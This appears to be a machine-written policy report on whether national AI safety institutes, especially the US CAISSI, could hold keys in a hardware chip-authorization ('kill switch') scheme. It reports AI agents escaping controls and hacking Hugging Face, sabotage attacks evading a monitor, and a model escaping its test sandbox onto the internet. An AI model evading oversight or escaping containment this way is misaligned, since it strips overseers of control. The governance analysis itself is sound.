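# National AI safety institutes as signers of AI chip authorizations

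## The proposal for signed chip authorizations and the work of a signer

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic of machine learning. Developers train their most capable models on thousands of these chips at once in large data centres, then run the finished models on the same kind of chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons why governments take an interest in these chips. Outsiders can detect large groups of them by their power use, sellers can deny them to particular buyers, and officials can count the calculations they perform. Many proposals for governing AI therefore concern computing power, known in the field as compute.

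Some of these proposals would build a lock into the chip. The chip would work only while it regularly received a digitally signed message, called an authorization, from bodies that governments and companies trust. Each of these bodies, called a signer, would hold a secret key and decide each period whether to sign. If too few signed, every chip in the scheme would stop, which is called a halt in this report. In an emergency, such as people losing control of an AI system, the signers could cause a halt by not signing.

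Several governments have founded AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. These institutes are plausible signers. No authorization scheme exists and no institute holds a signing key, so the case for or against them has to rest on what a signer's job requires and on the institutes' record up to December 2026.

### Buterin's proposal

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a version with a simple signing rule in a January 2025 essay (Buterin's *d/acc*, 2025). A year earlier he had argued for speeding up defensive technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software. Critics concerned with AI safety replied that superintelligent AI might be only about six years away, too soon for those defences to mature, and that somebody would also have to slow the dangerous technology down. Buterin preferred to do this through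 legal liability for the harm that AI systems cause, and kept the hardware lock in case liability proved too weak.

He wanted it to be possible to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90 to 99 percent for one to two years at a critical moment. The time would be used to prepare, and he thought a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He also expected compute to remain a good lever as the technology changed, because the quality of models has depended heavily on it over several generations of AI.

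Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would fit industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer devices, with a trusted component that controls whether the equipment runs. Each week, this component would need signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. If any signature were missing, the hardware would stop. Buterin did not say which bodies he had in mind.

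The signatures would also be device-independent, meaning that the same signature works on every chip. A signer could not authorize one company's data centre and withhold authorization from another's, because anyone who obtained the week's signatures could use them anywhere. The three signers could still cheat by announcing a halt and then passing the signatures privately to a data centre they favoured. As an optional remedy, Buterin suggests that the component also require a zero-knowledge proof (a mathematical proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true) that the signers had published the signatures on a blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can read. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes the same kind of cheating in a related design, where a group of governments publicly agrees on stricter rules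 for chips and a few of them secretly sign an extension of the old rules for their own data centres. The chips running on the extension have no way to detect that newer rules exist.

Buterin favours all-or-nothing control mainly because of armed forces. He considers militaries the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects any government that writes safety rules to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. A legal order to shut down data centres invites one such exemption after another. A lock that accepts only a universal signature allows none, and random inspections could confirm that the lock is present. He also wanted limits that fall on everyone equally, unlike export controls, under which one group of countries trusts itself and restricts the rest. He thought the weekly connection would be enough of a nuisance to discourage anyone from extending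 the scheme to laptops. Until the signers withheld a signature, the scheme would place little burden on developers.

Under this design, signers cannot stop one dangerous training run without stopping everything else that runs on covered chips. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object to full-chip shutdown because it disables harmless work along with dangerous work and creates a single point of failure. A mistaken halt by the signers would also do far more damage than a mistaken order against one laboratory.

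Other schemes would have signers approve individual training runs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (February 2024) describes chips that begin a large run only after every party has signed that workload, and compares the arrangement to permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons. The people with votes and vetoes must then learn enough about each run to judge it, which raises problems of commercial secrecy. Buterin's signers would not need information about individual runs, but they would need a view of the whole field and a reason strong enough to stop all of it.

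Buterin called the lock a stopgap. He wrote that work that needs a supercomputer today will probably fit on a laptop in about five years, and that a lock on industrial hardware will then no longer protect anyone.

### Signatures, thresholds and the power to halt

A digital signature depends on a pair of numbers that a computer generates together. The signer keeps one, the secret key, and publishes the other, the public key. To sign a message, the signer's equipment combines it with the secret key to produce a third number, the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching secret key and that nobody has altered the message since, but they cannot use the public key to produce new signatures. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes hardwiring the public key into the chip's circuits, so that someone who took the chip apart would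 find nothing secret in it.

The chip must also reject old authorizations, or its owner could replay last month's message forever. Petrie proposes that circuits in the chip generate a fresh random number, to which the authorizer replies with a licence valid for that number alone. This prevents replay, but it gives up device-independence, because each licence fits one circuit in one chip and the authorizer can therefore refuse individual chips. A universal authorization would have to carry a date instead, and the chip would need a clock that its owner could not turn back. A tally of the authorizations already used would not be enough, because an owner could leave chips switched off for thirty weeks, save the thirty unused messages, and use them during a halt. Aarne and Petrie's own scheme relies on an onboard clock for rules that expire after a few months.

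The number of signatures a chip requires is a separate choice. Under a k-of-n rule, chips run only if at least k of the n signers have signed, so n − k + 1 refusals stop them. Buterin's rule is 3-of-3, under which a single refusal is enough. Aarne and Petrie mention the opposite extreme, in which a licence from any one of several major states is sufficient, so chips stop only if all of those states refuse.

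Under a 3-of-3 rule, someone who steals one key cannot run any chips with it, because the other two signatures are still missing, but if one key is lost or destroyed, every chip stops until the signer recovers a copy. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, tamper-resistant devices to hold the keys, and licences that last long enough (days, in his design) for people to restore a broken connection or carry licences in by hand.

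The lock also responds the same way to a deliberate refusal and to silence. A signer can cause a halt by choice, under orders, because of a cyberattack or by missing a deadline. If one of the three signers were a national institute, the government that pays its staff and appoints its head could order it not to sign, and so stop the covered AI chips of every other country.

Aarne and Petrie take this danger seriously in their own design, where every major state or bloc must approve new rules for the chips. A state could threaten to let the current rules expire to extract concessions from the rest. In their worst case, a state secretly finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign, which disables its rivals' chips while its own keep running. They also present the opposite view, that a veto for every major stakeholder is desirable when the technology could affect human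 survival.

Device-independence partly restrains this kind of blackmail, because a government that forces a halt stops its own chips too. A government whose companies own a large share of the world's chips would badly damage its own economy, but a small state with few data centres could make the same threat and lose much less directly. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, because this authority concentrates leverage over other countries and many states will not accept it. Researchers have suggested spreading the authority among several jurisdictions, but according to Ansari nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail.

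### The state of the chip hardware

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported in September that no single kill switch for AI exists. Companies have safeguards, but these cover only their own systems. OpenAI rebuilt its response procedures after a group of its AI agents escaped their intended controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the new procedures, a monitoring system alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic focuses on testing whether monitors can detect sabotage, and half of 40 simulated attacks escaped its monitor in all ten trials. Axios also reported that several Anthropic researchers had warned that week that AI outside human control could destroy humanity. Later in the autumn, leaders of AI laboratories called for limits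 on the pace of development.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed an "operating license" for AI chips, enforced by a lock in the hardware. Engineers and policy researchers now usually call the idea offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares the licences to temporary passwords. Each one unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator obtains another. The chip does not need a permanent internet connection, because the operator can bring it the licence on a storage device. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers unlock later through firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip.

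In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) estimate that a firmware version for AI chips needs less than a year of further research, and note that manufacturers could install it on existing chips through an update. They rate its resistance to tampering as low. Such a lock might hold against an ordinary company, but a government with a strong reason to keep its chips running through a halt would be much harder to stop.

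Petrie's embedded off-switch addresses that weakness. The design scatters thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling a necessary function such as addition or data routing. Each circuit keeps an allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with every operation. When the allowance is zero, the circuit blocks its function and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would therefore have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the logic beside them. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would occupy about half a percent of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip with 80 billion transistors. These figures are for a design that exists only on paper. Petrie mainly considers the threat from a secret private project with a billion dollars to spend, and treats defending against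 a hostile state with physical access to the chips as a more ambitious goal.

Ma and Forzani tested another way of restricting chips, using a simulated Nvidia A100, an older model. They left the chip on but reduced the memory resources that AI calculations depend on. Performance fell by up to 80 percent when an eighth of a resource remained available. Such a mechanism could make a halt less destructive, because the chip continues to do other work. But even if every chip in the world had it, an 80 percent slowdown would fall short of Buterin's 90 to 99 percent.

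Ansari's survey of April 2026 sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use. Software that checks a chip's location is "near-term", while embedded off-switches still need research and development. The mechanism closest to Buterin's, in which several parties must sign before chips will work on a training run, is in the lowest category, "speculative", because nobody has built a prototype. Ansari lists how to choose the signers and what should happen when one does not respond among the open questions. Engineers can probably work out how to manage the keys, but these two questions are for governments to decide.

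Commercial pressure also slows the work. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), security is especially hard to achieve when the same chip must both run the AI workload and police it, because strengthening the security may delay the whole product. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop governance mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. The critics Buterin was answering expected superintelligence in about six years.

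The wait for deployment matters because a halt can shut down only the chips that have the lock. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that chips already in data centres will remain outside any hardware scheme for a substantial transition period. To see how long Buterin's target might take to reach, suppose that the world's AI compute doubled every year, every new chip had the lock and nobody retired an old one. Chips with the lock would provide 90 percent of all compute after a little more than three years, and 99 percent after between six and seven. Slower growth or a few manufacturers outside the scheme would lengthen both periods.

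Location checks are closer to use than any of this. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge and measures how long the answer takes. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100 chips. The Chip Security Act, a US anti-smuggling bill, would require some means of verifying where exported chips are. Its cosponsor Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could implement it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). The industry's trade association had called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In mid-November 2026 negotiators were still working on the bill as part of the annual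 defence legislation, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

The bill falls short of an authorization scheme. The committee text that Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export or transfer within foreign countries, so it would not reach American data centres, but Buterin's lock has to apply everywhere. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting up. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft of the Chip Security Act that avoids mandatory kill switches and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The bill's supporters have made progress on tracking chips but have left out the power to stop them from running, which a signer would need.

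### AI safety institutes as possible signers

All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* defines an AI safety institute as a specialised body with the backing of a state. The institutes study what advanced models can do, develop tests for them and advise governments, and several have since dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute's original mission, as quoted by the OECD, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institutes have three advantages as signers. They employ technical staff who examine advanced models, which few other public bodies do. They belong to different governments, so no single government controls them all. They also already work together. Technical experts from nine countries and the European Union arranged to meet in San Francisco in November 2024 as a network of institutes. CSIS's *The AI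 Safety Institute International Network* (2024) lists the network's initial members as the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia.

Buterin asked for international bodies, however, and the network's members are national institutes, except for the European Union's. If three institutes each held a key, their three governments would in effect each hold a veto, unless the law gave the institutes real protection from their own ministers. The network might hold a key jointly, but it would need a way to make decisions as one body.

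No published proposal appears to name the institutes as holders of chip keys. Authors who discuss who should authorize chips usually suggest other parties. Petrie suggests domestic regulators or the countries in an international agreement, but leaves the decision outside the scope of his paper. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention a national regulator or a treaty body, and Aarne and Petrie mention major states or blocs of states.

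The nearest precedent is the treaty recommended in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). Developers training a model above a certain amount of compute would have to satisfy the institutes that it posed no unacceptable risk. If they failed, the states in the treaty would have to make them pause. The institutes would judge the risk, but enforcement would be left to governments, which could argue, delay or refuse. If the institutes also held keys for signing chip authorizations, they could stop the chips by withholding a signature, without any further decision by a state. This would make their decisions much harder to ignore, but it would also remove the last chance for anyone else to correct a bad one.

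### Five tests for a signer

In an ordinary week, a signer's staff would review what they know about the most advanced AI systems, a responsible official would decide whether to sign, and a secure device would sign the new authorization before the previous one ran out. The official would nearly always decide to sign, but the role exists for the rare week when they should not. To handle both situations, a candidate needs judgement, authority, independence, reliability and acceptance by other states.

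Judgement is the ability to recognise a week that justifies a halt. Existing tests of models give limited help with this. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK institute's own statement that such tests cannot certify a system as safe, and cite an argument that a model that does well on a test of dangerous knowledge is not necessarily dangerous in practice. A body with good judgement would see the strongest models of several developers, including unreleased ones, and would decide in advance what evidence should lead it to withhold its signature. A body would lack this judgement if it learned of a dangerous system from the press, or could not say what its own test results implied for a decision as large as a halt.

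A signer also needs legal authority, because a halt would cost companies enormous sums and they would challenge it in court. To pass this test, a body must have a statute or treaty that gives it the power to sign and to refuse, and that states the grounds for doing either. An advisory office without that legal basis fails, however expert its staff, because a judge could quickly order it to sign.

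Independence needs its own test because legal power is of little use if someone else directs it. An independent signer could refuse to sign when its own government wanted the chips to run, and could sign when its government wanted a halt for diplomatic advantage. Secure funding and a head whom ministers cannot easily dismiss would be evidence of independence. A body would fail the test if a minister could decide the matter with a phone call, or if it depended on the goodwill of AI companies for access to their models.

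A signer must also sign on time 52 times a year for as long as the scheme lasts. Under 3-of-3, a signer that missed one deadline in a thousand would have about a one-in-twenty chance each year of causing an accidental halt. To be reliable, a signer needs spare staff, keys and backups stored where an intruder can't destroy them, and funding that continues through elections and budget disputes so that it doesn't have to close.

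Acceptance by other states is the test a signer can control least. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand their own veto before accepting shared rules for chips. A national law that strengthens a signer's authority at home may also make foreign governments trust it less. A candidate passes if the governments whose territory holds most of the world's AI chips, including rivals, let their data centres depend on its signature, rather than seeing its key as another country's weapon and buying or building chips without the lock.

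## The United States institute

A chip authorization scheme that the US government rejected would cover little, because American companies develop the strongest AI models and design most of the chips that run them. The US institute also examines many of those models before their public release, which gives it much of the technical knowledge a signer needs. Its weakness is that it is part of the government, and officials repeatedly changed its leaders, its tasks and its freedom to publish during 2026.

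### Origins, budget and the renaming of 2025

The Commerce Department founded the institute as the US AI Safety Institute soon after President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023. It placed the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. According to MeriTalk, the institute announced testing agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and that November it founded the network of institutes. President Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on the first day of his second term but kept the institute. His administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

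An Associated Press report of November 8, 2026, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the institute tiny and puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its director answers to the head of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary, who answers to the president. Congress has not written the institute into law, although several bills would do so. The commerce secretary can therefore change its name, tasks or leadership unilaterally.

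Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reorganised the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The tasks he set out still appear on the institute's page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, with "SI" in place of "AI". The institute became industry's main contact in the government for testing. It was to compare American systems with those of adversaries and look for hidden malicious behaviour in the adversaries' systems. It was also to represent American interests abroad, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to secure US dominance of international standards.

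The change removed much of the institute's original breadth, along with the word "safety". The new tasks direct its national security evaluations to "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The examples do not include people losing control of an AI system, which is the emergency that chip authorizations are mainly for. In March 2026, the institute's chief of staff presented five focus areas, which covered the adoption of American AI, its security, and competition with China (NIST slides, 2026). The institute's staff could still notice a loss of control, but this would fall outside their stated priorities.

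The institute's daily work changed less than its mandate. Developers kept submitting unreleased models under agreements the institute had renegotiated to match the administration's priorities, and the institute kept building benchmarks and publishing comparisons.

### The testing record

By May 5, 2026, the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. That day it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can measure everything a model can do, including what it would normally refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

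Outsiders can see little of this work. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public reporting, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The institute's methods are easier to follow in its assessments of Chinese models, three of which it published between May and July 2026.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examines a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June with open weights, so anyone could download the trained model. The testers downloaded it and ran it on the institute's own cloud servers. They reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check their setup, then ran GLM-5.2 and several rivals on nine benchmarks in cyber skills, software, science and mathematics. For American models, they used versions with some safeguards switched off, which only the developers could provide.

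The testers combined the scores using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each task's difficulty together. On the institute's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, a model 400 points stronger should solve it about 91 percent of the time.

The table gives some of the percentage scores. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 are Anthropic models, and GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's.

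| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into working attacks | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
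| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

The institute concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. Its overall ability matched that of an OpenAI model from December 2025, about six months older, and its cyber ability matched that of an Anthropic model from February 2026. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 fell between two more recent Anthropic models in coding ability. On a private software benchmark, whose tasks could not have leaked into training data, the institute found it well below even the February model. In the institute's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused to develop attacks when the testers stated no such purpose. This careful work shows that the institute can contradict a developer's account of its own product, at least when the developer is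 Chinese and the weights are public.

The institute evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, jointly with the UK institute. CAISI (2026) published the evaluation on July 23, a week after the model's release. The main exercise is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On ExploitBench, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. The evaluators cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in. They also estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what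 they could run.

These assessments satisfy part of the test of judgement, because a signer needs to know what each model can do and the institute measures this competently. But the scores are somewhat uncertain, which would matter if a halt depended on one. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report gives that model 21.4 percent on ExploitBench, while its Kimi K3 assessment gives the same model 24 percent without explaining the difference. A gap that small hardly affects a ranking, but it could decide whether a model crosses a fixed threshold.

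Timing is a harder problem. The institute took a week for a preliminary look at Kimi K3, and its study of GLM-5.2 was complete 22 days after the model's release. A signer who decides every week would often have to act on preliminary results, or sign two or three more times while a full evaluation was still running.

The institute has also never published a level of risk at which it would want AI development to stop. Its reports rank models and describe their safeguards, as its mandate requires. In August, Kimi K3 escaped from a testing environment onto the open internet, according to a letter from Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China. An outside researcher reported the escape. The institute had warned of part of the danger, since the joint assessment had already found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive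 cyber operations. The institute had measured the model's skill at attacking networks, but the escape raised the separate question of whether the model would stay where its operators put it.

A halt would also hinder the institute's own testing. Its staff ran GLM-5.2 on recent Nvidia chips in the cloud, and a universal lock would stop those chips too. Unless the institute kept enough older hardware without the lock, its staff would have to advise on when to resume without being able to run new tests on the strongest models.

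### Executive Order 14409 and the power to stop a model

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presented it as a measure to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the United States ahead in AI. Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several departments to create a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the civilian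 cybersecurity agency and representatives of the Defense Department. NIST has a consulting role in the section as a whole but is not on the list for this decision.

Developers may then ask the government whether a model qualifies, and may give officials access to it for up to 30 days before offering it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. Participation is voluntary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly, or if the review period is too short to reveal the risks. It also found the order unclear about which organisations should do the technical work and, since it provides no new money, what resources they would have.

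A clause in the order provides that nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The clause limits how officials may read the order but does not prevent Congress from passing a licensing law, and it concerns models rather than chips. Still, a weekly authorization that developers needed to train anything would come very close to such a requirement, and neither this order nor any other gives the institute the power to withhold it. The institute's mandate consists of voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and advice, so it clearly fails the test of authority.

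The government stopped a model within days of the order. In the second week of June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could later reach other laboratories. Amazon had taken its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not oversee AI testing, while the institute's director held technical meetings in Washington. The United States therefore has officials who can act quickly against a dangerous model, but they are politicians using export powers, and the institute at most advises them.

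The episode also supports Buterin's insistence on signatures that work for every chip. Earlier in the year, the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". The administration's concern about Anthropic's models in June may have been entirely sincere, but a government in such a dispute could use control over individual licences to punish one company. Device-independent signatures would prevent this.

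### The instruction to stop publishing

On June 9 The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the officials behind the instruction. The pause came as concern grew that advanced models, including Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The institute would continue to test models and share the results within the government. Some officials complained that the order had given a new group work the institute was already doing. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

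The national security argument has some force, because a public table of which models write the best attacks helps attackers choose one, and test questions lose their value if they leak. But the institute's published reports contain scores and descriptions of its methods, not working attacks, and it can keep its most sensitive benchmarks private, as it did with PortBench. The critics did not oppose a larger role for the security agencies. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, praised the NSA's expertise in a letter of June 26 and asked the White House to let the institute keep publishing its research alongside the NSA's work. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the institute's reports on security flaws in Chinese models help American businesses avoid them. OpenAI had called for a stronger institute a week before the Journal's report.

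The pause did not apply to everything. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on July 17, more than five weeks after the reported instruction. Results for Kimi K3, also Chinese, followed six days later. Khanna complained that even on Chinese models the institute had stopped publishing findings on censorship and propaganda, although the administration's AI plan had told it to study them. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing its research, and the page under its newest name still presented the GLM-5.2 assessment as news.

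Khanna asked the Commerce Department to explain reports that the institute had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. In September the administration reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The administration later declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

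Control over what a signer publishes can matter as much as control over its key. If the US institute refused to sign, every government with covered chips would want to see its evidence. In Buterin's scheme, everyone would see that the signature was missing but not why, so a foreign government could not distinguish a real emergency from a move in a trade dispute. If the institute found a serious danger and its superiors told it to sign and keep quiet, there would be no public sign that anything was wrong. Other signers could check their own test results, but only if they had access to the same models.

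### Changes of leadership

The institute had three heads between April and July 2026. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, lost the post after four days in April. Khanna wrote that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall took over that month and resigned on July 20. A Commerce Department official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary, while Khanna cited public reporting that the White House had forced him out. Quartz (2026) reported that officials gave no reason for the resignation itself. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, also became the institute's acting director. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the permanent post was still vacant on November 8.

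Under a weekly scheme, about 16 authorizations would have fallen due during those months. A vacancy alone need not cause an accidental halt, because an acting director can sign routine authorizations and a well-designed procedure would let a deputy sign them too. Refusing to sign would be harder, because a director would have to defy officials who had recently replaced two predecessors, one of them within a week. An acting head who also runs the parent agency, and whose superiors are choosing a successor, is in an even weaker position to refuse.

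Funding is the other threat to the institute's reliability. Ten million dollars would probably cover guarding a key and signing once a week, but the institute would have to take the money from the budget for the testing its decisions depend on. Annual funding can also lapse, as it did when the federal government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, long enough to span six weekly signatures. Under a 3-of-3 rule, a spending dispute in Washington could therefore halt covered chips worldwide, unless Congress funded the signer separately or required its staff to keep working.

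### The renaming to CAISSI and the move toward the White House

In late September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate policy, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The institute had its new name by mid-October, but its list of tasks changed only in terminology. A treaty naming the institute as a signer would still have needed a second correction in 16 months, unless it had a clause covering successor bodies. Chip designers would face a similar problem, because a public key built into a circuit stays there for the life of the chip. Someone would have to guarantee that the secret key passed intact from each version of the institute to the next.

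The change in reporting lines was more serious. On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed an account by the news site The Information, which cited a White House official as saying that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the institute, according to a senior Commerce Department official. The White House official said coordination problems with the department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions on AI.

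In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former government officials, that the institute's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts should make such decisions. Supporters of the arrangement thought it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers.

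Coordination is a reasonable aim for an advisory body. In June, according to Axios, Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, and Bessent's side thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. Officials who test models would be more useful if someone in the White House read their results. But closeness to the White House is harmful in a signer. A separate key is valuable because its holder might disagree with the president, and staff who report to presidential aides are unlikely to do so for long. An informal arrangement is worse than a formal one, because no document shows a court or a foreign government who gave an instruction. The institute therefore fails the test of independence, and by a wider margin than it did before the changes of 2026.

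### Ties to the military

Buterin required that at least one of the three signers have no military affiliation. The US institute would meet this condition if only the organisation chart mattered. It belongs to a civilian department, its mandate gives it the lead on unclassified evaluations only, and the aides who are to supervise its officials work in civilian offices.

The institute's work is harder to separate from the armed forces. Its tasks include developing and conducting evaluations with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and its agreements with developers allow classified testing. Since June the NSA, part of the Defense Department, has decided which models the government's framework covers. If the institute relied on that framework for its weekly decision, a military agency would determine which systems the institute examined first. In October Trump put the director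 of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of coordinating federal efforts to keep the country's lead in AI.

The administration also wants the armed forces to use more AI. On June 5, three days after the executive order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which tells the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Congressional Research Service describes the memorandum's purpose as accelerating the use of AI for national security. If those agencies came to depend on covered chips, a halt would shut down their systems too, and they would have a strong reason to press the institute to sign. Buterin wanted the non-military signer to resist this kind of pressure, so the US institute could at best be one of the other two signers.

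### Acceptance by other governments

Foreign governments would read the institute's description of its job before they let their data centres depend on its key. That job includes defending American companies against foreign regulation and ensuring American dominance of standards. China's government would find Chinese AI systems listed under adversaries, and would see that the assessments the institute published in 2026 concentrated on the flaws of Chinese models. Those flaws may be real, as the tests of GLM-5.2 suggest, but Beijing would have no reason to regard the testers as neutral, so it would have a strong incentive to build chips without the lock.

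Allied governments have had better experience with the institute. It founded the network, and British and American testers produced the Kimi K3 assessment together within a week. However, allies learned from Lutnick's controls on Anthropic that one American official could cut off access to a leading model. By the following week he was discussing wider access to advanced models on the sidelines of the G7 summit. The White House has also asked developers to withhold models from British testers. Device-independence would protect allies from being cut off selectively, but not from the threat of a general halt.

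## The United Kingdom institute

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute in November 2023 at an AI safety summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. It was the first of its kind, and other countries, including Canada and Singapore, have since set up their own. Ministers renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It has more money than the US institute, and its published research directly addresses the risk of people losing control of an AI system. But most of the strongest models it tests belong to American companies, and in September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked two of these companies to stop sharing new models with the institute.

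### Status, money and legal powers

The institute is legally part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), where it began as a directorate, or internal division. Parliament has never passed an Act to establish it, so ministers can redirect its research, merge it with another body or close it without a vote.

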